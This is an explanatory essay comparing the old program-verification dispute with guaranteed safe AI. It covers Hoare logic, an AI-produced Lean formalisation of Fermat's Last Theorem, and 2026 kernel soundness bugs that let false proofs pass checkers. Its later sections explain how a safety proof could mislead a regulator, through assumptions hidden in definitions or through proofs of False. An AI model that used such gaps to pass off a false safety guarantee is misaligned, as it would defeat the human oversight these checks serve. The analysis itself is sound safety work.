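# The program verification controversy and guaranteed safe AI: where the comparison holds and where it fails

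## What a program proof claims, and what guaranteed safe AI claims

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or system, as modelled, meets a stated specification. A test checks whether a program gives the expected results on chosen inputs, while a proof covers every input the specification allows. Researchers have worked on formal verification since the 1960s, and from the late 1970s to the early 1990s computer scientists and philosophers argued, often heatedly, about whether it could ever justify trust in a real computer.

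In 2024, a group of researchers made a similar promise about artificial intelligence. They proposed that developers should equip powerful AI systems with a quantitative safety guarantee, ideally a proof, and called the approach guaranteed safe AI (GS AI). Many objections from the older dispute seem to apply to this proposal too. To judge whether they do, we need to state both claims exactly, and it is easiest to start with a one-line program.

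### A proof about one line of code

In 1969 the computer scientist Tony Hoare set out a way of reasoning about programs from axioms in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, building on Robert Floyd's earlier work on reasoning about flowcharts. Hoare's method centers on a three-part statement, which textbooks now write as {P} C {Q} and call a Hoare triple. C is a piece of program, and P and Q, the precondition and postcondition, are mathematical assertions about the values of the program's variables. The triple means that if P is true when C starts, and C finishes, then Q is true when C finishes.

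Take the single instruction y := x + 1, which computes x + 1 and stores the result in y. The claim is that if x starts at zero or above, y ends at one or above:

{x ≥ 0} y := x + 1 {y ≥ 1}

The proof needs two of Hoare's rules. His axiom of assignment covers instructions of the form y := e, where e is any expression. The instruction gives y the value of e, so whatever must be true of y afterwards must be true of e beforehand. We can therefore find a correct precondition mechanically by replacing every y in the postcondition with e. His rule of consequence lets us replace a precondition with any assertion that implies it. The argument over the integers is then as follows.

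1. The postcondition is y ≥ 1. Putting x + 1 for y gives x + 1 ≥ 1, so the axiom of assignment yields {x + 1 ≥ 1} y := x + 1 {y ≥ 1}.
2. If x ≥ 0, adding 1 to both sides gives x + 1 ≥ 1.
3. So x ≥ 0 implies the precondition in step 1, and the rule of consequence yields {x ≥ 0} y := x + 1 {y ≥ 1}.

These three lines cover infinitely many cases, which no amount of testing could do. But step 2 relies on a fact about the integers, and no computer can represent all the integers. Hoare dealt with this before he stated any rules about programs. He described three things a machine may do when a sum exceeds the largest number it can store, and illustrated each on a toy machine whose only numbers are 0, 1, 2 and 3. When x starts at 3 on that machine and the arithmetic wraps round, 3 + 1 gives 0, so y is 0 and the triple is false. If the machine instead stays at its largest number, y is 3 and the triple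 is true. If the machine has no result for the sum and never completes the program, the triple is also true, though unsatisfyingly, because it covers only runs that finish.

Hoare's remedy was to make programmers write down their assumptions. If a proof relies on a particular overflow rule, the programmer must include that rule in the preconditions. Here, the programmer could also exclude the largest number with the precondition 0 ≤ x < max.

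Hoare's original method does not prove that a program will finish. His example is a program that divides x by y through repeated subtraction, leaving a quotient q and a remainder r. A twelve-line formal proof shows that if the program finishes, x = r + y × q and r is smaller than y. The proof requires only that y be a non-negative integer. If y = 0, the program subtracts zero for ever, but the proof is still valid. Hoare described what the proof establishes as necessary but not sufficient for correctness. The bibliography of *Fifty years of Hoare's Logic* (2019), a survey of the field, lists later versions of the method for Java programs, for communicating parallel processes and for bounds on running time.

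### Specification, kernel and trusted base

In a Hoare triple, P and Q together make up the specification, a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. When people in this field call a program correct, they mean only that it agrees with its specification. The proof above is therefore no use to someone who wanted y to be twice x.

For serious work, people now write such proofs in a proof assistant, software such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq) that checks every step. Finding a proof may take cleverness, a great deal of computation or a neural network's guesses, but checking a finished proof takes none of these. A proof assistant therefore leaves the checking to a small core program, the kernel, which accepts or rejects each proof regardless of who or what produced it. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) cites a checker for the Metamath system that is only 300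 lines of Python.

The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for a proof's conclusion to hold but is not covered by the proof. For the one-line program, it includes the kernel, the compiler that turns y := x + 1 into machine instructions, the processor that carries them out, and the assumption that the processor's arithmetic matches the axioms. A verification project can shrink this base, for instance by proving the compiler correct, but cannot eliminate it, because the new proof also needs a checker and the checker needs a machine to run on.

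Hoare described the same idea without using the term. He imagined proofs that covered the program, its compiler and the hardware design together, and wrote that one could then predict a program's results "with a confidence limited only by the reliability of the electronics". Even then, the physical circuits would remain outside the proof. He also limited the method to cases where someone can state the user's intentions rigorously, as assertions about the values of variables, and critics later emphasized this limit much more strongly. Forty years later, Hoare (2009) wrote in *Retrospective* that verification cannot protect against errors in the specification itself.

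### The dispute from 1979 to 1988

Four publications mark the main lines of attack on the hope of 1969.

- 1979: De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that theorems earn belief because mathematicians read, discuss and reuse their proofs, and that nobody would ever do this with proofs of programs.
- 1985: Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, argued that a correctness proof connects a program to a model of the world, while no theory connects the model to the world.
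- 1985: David Parnas, a software engineer who had resigned from an advisory panel on the American Strategic Defense Initiative, argued that nobody could build trustworthy software for a missile shield whose operating conditions nobody could know in advance.
- 1988: James Fetzer, a philosopher, argued that a proof can establish facts about a program as an abstract object but not about the physical machine that executes it.

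The earliest of these arguments had circulated since 1977, when De Millo, Lipton and Perlis used the same title for a conference paper. They said they had no quarrel with proofs about small algorithms, which people do read and discuss, but they denied that such proofs add up to a proof about a billing system or an operating system. Smith thought program verification was an important and useful technology but objected to its name, because people who hear that a program has been "verified" will expect it to do what its owners intended.

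### The guarantee in guaranteed safe AI

The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave several existing research programmes a common name and definition. Its seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Tegmark and Omohundro. The paper argues that testing an AI system can find failures, but that a failed search for more does not show how many remain. It also argues that once AI systems become as safety-critical as aircraft or nuclear power plants, their developers should meet standards at least as strict.

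A GS AI guarantee has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which of those effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces or checks a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

The world model has no counterpart in the bare Hoare triple. Guaranteed safe AI adds it because, without one, a verifier can only establish facts about what a system outputs for given inputs. Whether an output causes harm depends on what happens afterward, so a proof about harm also needs an account of how the output affects the world.

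An appendix to the paper states this formally. The AI system's policy, π, is the rule by which it chooses actions given everything it has observed and done so far. The world model, m, takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and the next observation. It returns a set rather than a single distribution because the modellers may not know the probabilities. A set can represent both uncertainty that can be expressed as a probability (Bayesian) and uncertainty that cannot (Knightian). The specification, ψ, assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result falls within a set of values that someone has declared permissible.

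The definition leaves open what the number measures. Let it be the highest probability of harm that the world model allows when the system follows π, and let the permissible values be those from 0 up to some small ε. The guarantee then reads

ψ(π, m) ≤ ε

or, in words, the probability of harm under the world model is at most ε. With ε = 0 the claim becomes a proof that harm never occurs in the model. The choice of ε is not a technical matter. Dalrymple and colleagues want the specification to encode the level of risk that a society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The words "under the world model" do the same work as the precondition in a Hoare triple, since they state what has to be true for the rest to follow.

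In one of the paper's examples, the two claims are nearly the same. An AI system translates a program from one language to another, such as from C to Rust, and proves that the translation behaves like the original and lacks certain classes of security flaw. The world model consists of constraints on the program's inputs, which the paper calls preconditions, and a list of what an attacker can and cannot do. Hoare would have recognised most of this. Another example is a system that screens requests for synthetic DNA and must keep the risk of harmful use below a conservative bound. Its world model has to capture the relationship between molecular structure and disease, for which biologists have nothing like the axioms of arithmetic. The last example is an AI agent that proposes ways of stabilising the climate. The guarantee has the same form in every example, but the assumptions behind it grow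 from a line or two to a large part of natural science.

Under the definition, the world model should also cover all potential future effects of the system and its environment that bear on the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models on a scale, with a black-box simulator trained on data at the weak end. Causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models with a proof that they abstract correctly from the laws of physics rank higher still. The scale for verifiers has eleven levels, from no guarantee to a proof short enough for people to read, and they consider only the top three strong. Their definition is looser, since it also admits guarantees that hold only in the limit of unlimited computation. Two systems could both satisfy the definition and offer very different degrees of assurance, depending on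 the world model, specification and kind of verifier behind each.

### The stronger claim of 2023

A year earlier Tegmark and Omohundro had made a bolder case. Their subtitle calls provably safe systems "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of intellectual work). Their main argument starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, under which any statement that is true in every structure satisfying a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They reason that because computers have finitely many states, if a safety property of a computer system has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. A sufficiently capable AI may find that way and, if it is malicious, will use it.

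The reasoning holds for a closed machine. If the axioms describe the machine completely and a safety property does not follow from them, then some possible run of the machine breaks the property. But axioms about people, cities or living cells will be incomplete, and so will also be true of many worlds unlike the actual one. A missing proof may then show only that the description has a gap. The theorem also gives no bound on the length of a proof, so even for a closed machine there may be a proof that nobody can find. And the argument concerns whether proofs exist, not whether anyone needs to produce them. Tegmark and Omohundro grant that an infrastructure could in theory be provably safe without anyone writing out or checking a proof. They answer that an adversary can manipulate beliefs and manufacture evidence but cannot forge a valid proof. In the section that defends the subtitle, they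 soften their claim and call the approach "likely the only way" to avoid existential risk.

The 2024 paper is more cautious, though its abstract still argues for the "necessity" of the approach. In the discussion section, Dalrymple and colleagues concede that GS AI may not be the only route to quantitative guarantees, and suggest that researchers might instead extract a readable policy from an opaque AI system and prove properties of that policy directly. They also recommend a portfolio of methods that includes low-effort tests, ambitious proofs, and monitors that watch a deployed system for signs that the world model is wrong.

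The two papers also differ in what they propose to build. Tegmark and Omohundro expect the powerful systems in a safe future to be ordinary software that carries its own proof, and generally not neural networks, whose workings they consider too messy to verify. Special hardware would run only programs that carry such a proof. Their example requirements are absolute, such as that an AI never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons. Dalrymple and colleagues take no position on how the AI system is made. It may be a neural network that nobody understands, provided the verifier can use the world model to establish that the system, or each output it proposes, stays within the bound. Someone can therefore reject the claim that proof is the only path and still accept the 2024 guarantee, because that guarantee holds only to the degree that the world model is right.

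### Which part each objection attacks

A guarantee of either kind breaks down into the same few parts, although a one-line program leaves some of them almost empty.

| Part | In the x + 1 proof | In guaranteed safe AI | Objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | Three lines | A certificate, possibly far too long to read | De Millo and colleagues |
| Checker | A reader, or a kernel | The program that checks the certificate | None of the four |
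| Specification | x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 1 | A formal account of harm, and ε | De Millo and colleagues, Smith |
| Machine | Compiler, processor, overflow rule | The same, plus sensors and actuators | Fetzer |
| Environment | Whatever supplies x | Everything the world model describes | Smith, Parnas |
| Learned component | None | The AI system, and often parts of the world model | None of the four |

Some of these matches are looser than the table shows. De Millo and colleagues appear twice because they made a point about specifications as well as the argument about readers. A requirement begins as an informal wish, they argued, so the step from the wish to a formal statement must be informal too. Smith's distinction between model and world fits GS AI more closely than it fitted Hoare's work. A Hoare triple about x and y does not mention the world, and Smith had to explain to his audience that a model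 was involved at all. GS AI makes the model explicit and builds the guarantee around it. This answers the complaint that verifiers hide their assumptions, but it does not supply the theory Smith found missing, of how a model relates to the thing it models.

The checker drew little attention at the time. People wrote the proofs, and wrote few of them, so a faulty checker was a minor worry. De Millo and colleagues imagined a programmer who receives the message "VERIFIED" from an automatic system, and supposed for the sake of argument that the system had made no mistake. They asked how much the programmer would then know about whether the program was safe or dependable.

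The dispute did not cover learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training and not from instructions that a person wrote. The closest these texts come is a passing remark by De Millo and colleagues about numerical algorithms that engineers used to design aeroplanes and drill oil wells, and that worked for reasons nobody could give. They wrote that one could not even formulate the input conditions for such code, let alone formalise them. Their example was Reverse Cuthill-McKee, a procedure that had beaten its predecessor in laboratory tests and in daily use for years before anyone could prove it superior. Programmers kept using it during those years, although any program that contained it was unverifiable by the verifiers' standards.

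## Proofs that no person reads

Programmers trusted the Reverse Cuthill-McKee algorithm because they had used it for years and it worked. De Millo and colleagues thought that mathematicians come to trust theorems in much the same way, and they based their case against program verification on that comparison.

### The social process argument

The argument starts with errors in mathematical proofs. Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture, that four colours are enough for any map, stood for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw. In a more recent case, an American and a Japanese group of topologists announced contradictory results about the same object. The groups exchanged proofs, but neither could find a mistake in the other's. The Japanese group backed down only after a third group produced a proof that agreed with the American result.

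If a proof does not settle the matter by itself, something else must. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis described what happens to a theorem that people end up believing:

1. Its author explains the proof to colleagues, and thinks again if they are unmoved.
2. A draft circulates, referees read it and a journal publishes it.
3. Readers restate the proof in their own terms, which produces new versions. Gauss alone found at least half a dozen proofs of his law of quadratic reciprocity, and by 1979 mathematicians had more than fifty.
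4. Other people generalise the theorem, use it in further proofs or build bridges with it, and each success adds to their confidence.
5. The theorem turns out to connect with other branches of mathematics.

Few theorems get this far, and simple, attractive ones have the best chance. The paper cites an estimate that mathematicians publish 200,000 theorems a year, most of which get no attention.

Program proofs fail at the start because nobody will read them. A proof about even a small program can fill dozens of pages with routine substitutions, and De Millo and colleagues called such proofs "long and involved but shallow". If nobody reads a proof, nobody will restate, generalise or reuse it, and people can only take it on faith or reject it. Some verifiers conceded this for ordinary software but wanted an exception for air-traffic control and missile systems. De Millo and colleagues replied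 that high stakes do not make a proof any easier to read.

The paper also considered having a machine read the proofs. It called fully automatic verification "out of the question", partly because logicians had shown that even simple statements can have impossibly long formal proofs. It then supposed that a machine could do it anyway, and described a programmer who receives the message "VERIFIED" with a 20,000-line proof about 300 lines of code. The programmer still does not know within what limits the program will work, or what will happen outside them. The message may even do harm, because people who think a structure is provably right tend to remove its safeguards. The designers of Euclid, a programming language intended for verification, had made no special provision for handling run-time errors because they expected every Euclid program to be verified.

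The paper makes two independent claims. The first is that nobody has good reason to believe an unread proof. The second is that even a sound proof establishes less than the word "verified" suggests.

### Replies from the verifiers

The computer scientist Moshe Vardi answered the claim about belief in an editorial in Communications of the ACM. He agreed that proofs need a social process, but argued that in a proof assistant such as Isabelle people can confine it to the small logical core, called the kernel. Many people read, discuss and reuse the kernel, and their confidence in it carries over to every proof it accepts, however dull. The argument depends on the kernel being free of faults, which is the subject of the next section.

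When a kernel checks the proofs, it no longer matters much that program proofs are long and shallow, because computers are good at tedious and mostly trivial work. In a 2019 thread titled *Fetzer* on a system-safety mailing list, one contributor agreed with De Millo and colleagues that formal proofs of programs are impenetrable, but did not think this was much of a worry.

Ivan Gavran revisited the 1979 arguments in an August 2026 post. According to Aktagon Signals' *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (2026), a machine-written summary of the post, he accepted the social process point but thought it counted against only one motive for verification and was never a reason to give it up. He rejected the fear that an automatic "VERIFIED" would make programmers careless, because he thought it assumed the worst about tools and engineers. His view is an opinion about how engineers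 behave, and the Euclid designers are at least one counterexample.

De Millo and Lipton have not changed their minds. In June 2021 they discussed the paper in public with Harry Lewis, who had reprinted it in a collection of classic computer science papers. William Gasarch, who attended, reported in Computational Complexity's *I went to the "debate" about Program Verif and the Lipton-Demillo-Perlis paper* (2021) that all three agreed with it. According to his notes, computer assistance was the only hope for proofs of correctness, but it had trouble with scale. A program of 100,000 lines counted as large in 1979, and programs now run to millions.

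A year later Lipton (2022), in *Discussion About Proving—Again*, reduced the case to two points, that the correctness of real systems is a tangle of special cases and that the proof methods of mathematics do not suit huge, complicated statements. Both points concern the size of what someone has to prove, and neither mentions readers. The 1979 paper had also raised the problem of size but had not put it first. Vardi's answer does not address this version, since a kernel checks whatever statement it receives.

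### Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean

A large project is now testing the doubt about scale. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The 1979 paper listed Cauchy, Lamé and Kummer among those who wrongly thought they had proved it. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, in 129 pages. Since 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led a community project to formalise the theorem, which means writing a proof in Lean in enough detail for a computer to check.

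In August 2026, Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, became the first to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. Dozens of copies of it worked in parallel as agents. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* gives a timeline of the run.

| Measure | Reported figure |
|---|---|
| Duration | 11 days, 7 to 17 August 2026 |
| Theorems in the final proof | 29,511, plus about 533,000 supporting lemmas |
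| Length | About 13 million lines, or 10.5 million without generated boilerplate |
| Model output | About six billion tokens (the units of text a model produces) |
| Axioms | Lean's three standard ones |
| Time to rebuild and check | 5 hours 52 minutes on 96 processor cores |

The proof is more than five times as long as Mathlib, the community library of Lean mathematics on which it builds. At fifty lines to a page, it would fill 260,000 pages. Anthropic says that people occasionally set priorities or offered encouragement, but that the only mathematics or Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. The mathematical ideas, however, came from people. Claude followed a 1995 exposition of the argument by Wiles and Richard Taylor, and adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and one other.

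Claude's first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. The agents succeeded on Prove2Me, a platform that Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher, had built with colleagues at Columbia University. Prove2Me holds a graph of theorem statements. An agent picks a statement and proves it assuming the statements directly beneath it are true, and other agents then prove those. The platform also keeps a plain-language description of each statement so that agents can search for results to reuse. DAPLab, the Columbia laboratory behind the platform, says this shared structure made the proof possible. But reuse was far from complete. By Claude's count, about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat one in another file word for word.

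Agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it. On the last day, a false lemma passed one agent's review, and another agent found a counterexample by computing a case that the reviewer had argued but not computed. These reviews look much like the social process described in 1979, but their purpose was to avoid wasted effort. The validity of the result did not depend on them, because Lean's kernel would not have accepted a proof of the false lemma.

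On the evening of 17 August the platform marked the theorem "Proved", a message nearly identical to the programmer's "VERIFIED". Within half an hour, one of the agents wrote to the team to explain the limits of this result. Prove2Me had checked each proof separately, so two statements whose proofs relied on each other would both pass, though neither would be established. The Anthropic team therefore recompiled everything outside the platform as a single project, set to fail if any proof was missing or if anything relied on an axiom beyond the three permitted. Those three are a rule that statements which imply each other are equal, a form of the axiom of choice, and a rule for treating related objects as equal.

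Two outside tools then checked the proof. The comparator, from the organisation that develops Lean, confirmed that the theorem matched a reference statement relying only on Mathlib, and replayed the whole proof through the kernel. A second kernel, nanoda, which other programmers wrote independently in Rust, also accepted every declaration, after small published changes to make it run faster.

We have only Anthropic's word for the figures on time, tokens and human involvement, but the proof is public and can be checked. Buzzard compiled the code and ran the standard checking tool himself, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. He told Anthropic that the code proves the theorem from only the axioms of mathematics, and that its many layers show that such machine-written work is robust enough to build on. In a blog post, Xena's *FLT* (2026), he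 congratulated the company and noted that the theorem was the last to be formalised on a well-known list of 100. He also wrote that the formalisation "adds nothing" to the mathematics. He had already put the chance that Wiles's proof was right at 99.9 per cent, and said most number theorists would put it at 100.

### Three jobs that readers did

The 1979 paper treats reading as a single activity, but the people who read Wiles's proof combined three jobs that the Fermat formalisation separates. They checked that each step was valid, made sure that the conclusion was the theorem everyone cared about, and learned why it was true.

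**Validity.** Wiles first presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap that he needed about a year and Taylor's help to close. A kernel now does this checking, even for a proof of 13 million lines, which no group of people could check. De Millo and colleagues granted that an automatic checker could exist only for the sake of argument, but one now does, and it handles a proof 650 times as long as they imagined.

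The Fermat case is weaker evidence that people will believe a theorem because a machine has checked it, since number theorists already believed this one. Other cases are stronger evidence. One reader of Gasarch's report pointed to the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres. Its proof is full of the ugly, special-purpose lemmas that, according to the 1979 paper, mathematicians would never absorb, yet formal verification made them more confident in it. In September 2026 Computational Complexity (2026) described mathematicians using Lean to stake a claim to a theorem before writing it up in a form others can follow. One of them, Buckmaster, held back a result because Lean had not yet verified it. Here a machine verifies the proof before there is an explanation to read, whereas in the 1979 account mathematicians come to believe a theorem after it has been explained.

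**The intended theorem.** The comparator did part of this job too, but it could only compare Claude's statement with one that people had already written into Mathlib. Someone still had to read that statement and agree that it expresses Fermat's claim. For Fermat's Last Theorem this takes a minute, because the statement is one line long and involves only whole numbers, addition and powers. The reader can ignore the thousands of definitions inside the proof. Claude often proved restricted versions of famous theorems along the way, but these cannot weaken the conclusion, because the kernel has checked every step from the axioms to that one line.

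A program's specification is rarely so short. Lipton told the 2021 audience that he had proved a program satisfied its specification, but it turned out that any program would satisfy that specification. The proof was valid, so a kernel would have accepted it.

The machine has made the least progress on **understanding**. About five hours after the agents finished a major part of the proof, one of them, prompted by a human reviewer's remark, reread the finished statements to work out which of two published arguments it had followed. Anthropic released the files without comments, alongside a separate written walk-through. In a comparison Anthropic published, Claude listed "Not readable as mathematics" first among the proof's drawbacks. It added that its versions of the famous intermediate theorems are too narrow for anyone to cite as the general results. When the team moved to a newer version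 of Lean and Mathlib, about a fifth of the proof files needed individual repair.

These drawbacks affect the later steps of the social process, in which people restate, generalise and reuse a result. The Lean community takes those steps seriously. Mathlib's rules require contributors to understand everything an AI has written for them, so a proof that the kernel accepts may still not get into the library. Buzzard's project, funded until 2029, is writing for people to read and reuse. In a passage from his post that a reader copied to Hacker News (2026), he rejected the idea that he now had nothing left to do. Anthropic itself does not think a formal proof should replace an explanation that people can follow, though it expects that formal proofs may be the only way to keep up with the volume of AI-generated mathematics.

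### What a regulator could learn from an unreadable safety proof

Suppose the developer of an AI system sends a regulator a proof that ψ(π, m) ≤ ε, which means that the probability of harm under the world model m is at most ε. An AI wrote the proof, and it is as long as the Fermat proof.

The regulator could check the proof without reading it. Its staff could run the check on their own computers, using two kernels by different programmers, much as Buzzard did. If both kernels accepted the proof, then barring a fault in the kernels, the inequality would follow from the stated definitions and axioms, even if the developer was dishonest or the AI that wrote the proof was untrustworthy. Very little other evidence about AI safety has this property. A report of test results, for example, depends on the people who chose and ran the tests.

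Lean can also print the axioms on which a theorem depends. This list is useful, but it leaves out assumptions written into definitions. If the modellers had added as an axiom the claim that a certain kind of DNA sequence is harmless, the list would include it. If they had instead written the claim into the definition of the world model m, the list would contain only the same three standard axioms as the Fermat proof, even though the biological claim was unproven.

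The regulator would therefore have to read the statement, including the full definitions of π, m and ψ, even though machine checking has removed the need to read the proof. Reading the statement takes more work as the world model grows. Lipton's later version of the objection mostly applies here, because a safety guarantee would have both a long statement and a long proof, unlike Fermat's Last Theorem, which has a short statement and a very long proof.

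In the Fermat run, the comparator's result was meaningful because Mathlib's statement existed before Claude started. A developer who writes both the statement and the proof can adjust the statement until a proof goes through. As a precaution, a regulator could publish its own world model, specification and value of ε in advance, and have a machine confirm that the developer proved exactly that.

The regulator would not learn why the system is safe, or by how narrow a margin. Anyone who reads the three-line proof that y := x + 1 gives y ≥ 1 can see where it uses the assumption x ≥ 0, and that if x were −1 the result would miss the target by one. The regulator could not tell from a kernel's acceptance of a proof which assumption mattered most, or whether a small error in it would raise the risk slightly or remove the bound altogether. This was the complaint in 1979 about the programmer with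 the "VERIFIED" message, and machine checking has not resolved it. It may be why the 2024 proposal for guaranteed safe AI puts a proof short enough for people to read at the top of its scale of verifiers.

Machines could recover some of what a reader would have seen. The regulator's staff could weaken one assumption at a time and rerun the check, although a failure would show only that this particular proof needs the assumption. They could also ask an AI to explain the proof. During the Fermat run, one agent worked out why a certain theorem excludes the prime number 2, and a regulator would want the same kind of explanation for a safety assumption. But no kernel checks an explanation in prose, so the regulator would again have to judge an argument by reading it. Anthropic states that it has not independently verified the mathematical claims in the reasoning it published.

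A safer course would be for the regulator to ask for more theorems. For instance, the developer could prove that the probability of harm stays below some larger figure if a given part of the world model is wrong by a given amount, and the kernel could check that too. But the regulator would have to decide which parts to ask about without having read the proof that would show which ones matter.

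## Errors in the proof checker

A regulator who runs two kernels on a safety proof must trust the kernels but not the proof's author. A soundness bug lets a kernel accept a proof of a false statement. A single such bug can make the kernel's acceptance of any theorem unreliable, because every statement follows from a contradiction. Anyone who gets the kernel to accept a proof of False, the logician's term for a statement that can never hold, can extend it into a proof of any theorem, including a bound on the probability of harm.

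People have long asked who verifies the verifier. The usual answer, which is Vardi's, is to confine the social process to a small kernel. The 2009 thesis *A self-verifying theorem prover* takes this approach. Its Level 1 checker accepts only the most primitive steps of logic, and the thesis leaves the soundness of that program to "the ordinary, social process". Levels 2 to 11 accept progressively larger steps, which makes proofs shorter and quicker to check.

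### Kernels, exported proofs and outside checkers

Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* compares two classic ways to build such a core. In the first, used in Isabelle, the programming language ensures that code can create a theorem only by calling a small set of trusted functions that carry out the rules of inference. In the second, used in Lean and Rocq, the automation writes out the complete proof as data, and the kernel checks it. Anyone can export that data and run a different checker on it. This satisfies the De Bruijn criterion, named after the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, which requires proofs that a simple, independent program can check.

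A sound kernel is not enough, because other software runs alongside it. Lean lets users write metaprograms, which run while Lean is reading a file and can change its notation, construct proofs or write to the disk. A dishonest author could use one to change what the word "theorem" does. Lean's manual therefore describes four checks of increasing strength. It distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, and classes unreviewed AI-written proofs as malicious.

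| Check | What happens | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Tick marks in the editor | The kernel accepts the proof during the author's session | Missing steps, and innocent bugs in the proof automation |
| List of axioms | Lean prints every axiom the theorem depends on | Gaps and invented axioms in earlier theorems |
| lean4checker | The kernel goes through the stored proofs again in a fresh run | Metaprograms that added a theorem without a check |
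| comparator | A sealed-off environment builds and exports the proof; outside it, the kernel checks the export and compares the theorem with a trusted statement | Attacks on the user's computer, and tricks that change what the theorem means |

Someone who passes a proof through all four still relies on Lean's logic, the kernel's implementation of that logic, comparator and its sealed environment, and the people who wrote the trusted statement. Checking the proof with a second kernel reduces reliance on the first kernel's implementation. Comparator can now run nanoda, the Rust kernel that also checked the Fermat proof, but the sample settings in Lean's documentation leave this option off. In a June 2026 talk, Lean (2026) listed four kernels and mentioned more, and argued that disagreements between independent kernels expose bugs that neither would catch alone.

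### Proofs of False in 2026

In a March 2026 experiment by Stérin, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 searched for soundness bugs with an expert's guidance and found seven proofs of False in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. This fitted Lean's reputation. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2026) states that nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel during its release history. But the developers of Lean 4 extended the kernel for speed, adding fast arithmetic on large numbers and direct support for more elaborate data types, and these extensions introduced some soundness bugs.

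On 22 July, four months after the clean result, Lean's developers released version 4.32.1 to fix a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Lean (2026) played down the bug's importance, with some reason. The exploit did not work against the comparator, and it needed a malicious metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel. A program in that position already has cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted.

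The next bug was worse. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture in Lean, which he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it, and the developers pushed a fix within the hour. The kernel had failed to check one part of a complicated kind of data-type definition. Version 4.32.2 came out the same day, and this time Lean (2026) warned that the exploit worked even against comparator.

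Kumar's proof had also passed nanoda. The forum user skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quoted at length from the explanation by Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator. nanoda checked the part that the official kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated fault: it did not verify a name in another kind of expression. The proof put an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted in the part that the official kernel skipped. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda fault separately, and a fix was available a week before Gopinathan's report, so only an outdated copy accepted the proof. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the Lean fix, suggested that models strong enough to find such bugs had simply become available.

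In the notes published with version 4.33.0 on 10 August, Lean (2026) listed five soundness bugs, including the two from July. Two of the five get past comparator unless the user also runs an outside checker. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used the company's internal models to find three more ways to prove False, two in the kernel and one in the runtime software underneath it. An OpenAI agent built two different exploits from one of the kernel faults, and nanoda catches both. The other kernel fault was also present in nanoda, and a single false proof passed both checkers. Lean (2026) pointed out that all three need deliberately constructed input, so they matter for proofs from untrusted sources and not for people checking their own work.

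The fixes reached users in version 4.33.1 on 21 August, four days after Claude's agents finished the genuine Fermat formalisation. The two kernels that first accepted that proof therefore probably had the shared fault. Nothing suggests that the proof exploits it, and anyone can check this by running the public files through current versions of the kernels.

In September the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, which presents a bogus proof, a few lines long, that Lean accepted. The article says the kernel was not at fault. Lean can save time by compiling a calculation to machine code, running it and taking the answer as an axiom. For one text-handling function, the compiled code and the logical definition gave different answers on an extreme input, and the company used the disagreement to derive a contradiction. Anyone who uses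 this shortcut adds the compiler to the trusted base. A proof's list of axioms shows whether it uses the shortcut, and the Anthropic team's rule of allowing only Lean's three standard axioms would have rejected this one. But outside checkers cannot recheck proofs of this kind, because they have no access to the compiler.

Like Lean, Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had soundness bugs, as Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* acknowledges in its discussion of the Collatz episode.

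### How much a second checker adds

Suppose each of two checkers wrongly accepts one in every thousand false proofs it receives. Write A for the event that the first checker accepts a false proof and B for the event that the second does. The probability that both accept it is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

If the two checkers' faults are independent, P(B given A) is still 10⁻³ and the product is 10⁻⁶. But suppose that one in ten of the first checker's mistakes comes from a misunderstanding built into both. P(B given A) is then about 0.1 and the product is about 10⁻⁴, a hundred times higher. Adding a third checker built on the same misunderstanding would barely lower it.

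Lean's checkers share some faults, sometimes because they share code. Lean4Lean, a kernel that Mario Carneiro wrote in Lean, had the Collatz fault because its treatment of data types was translated from the official kernel. nanoda did not have that fault, but it did have the shared fault from August, which Lean's developers believe Lean4Lean lacks. If they are right, each of these outside checkers could catch an error that the other misses, so running both gives a user better protection than running either alone.

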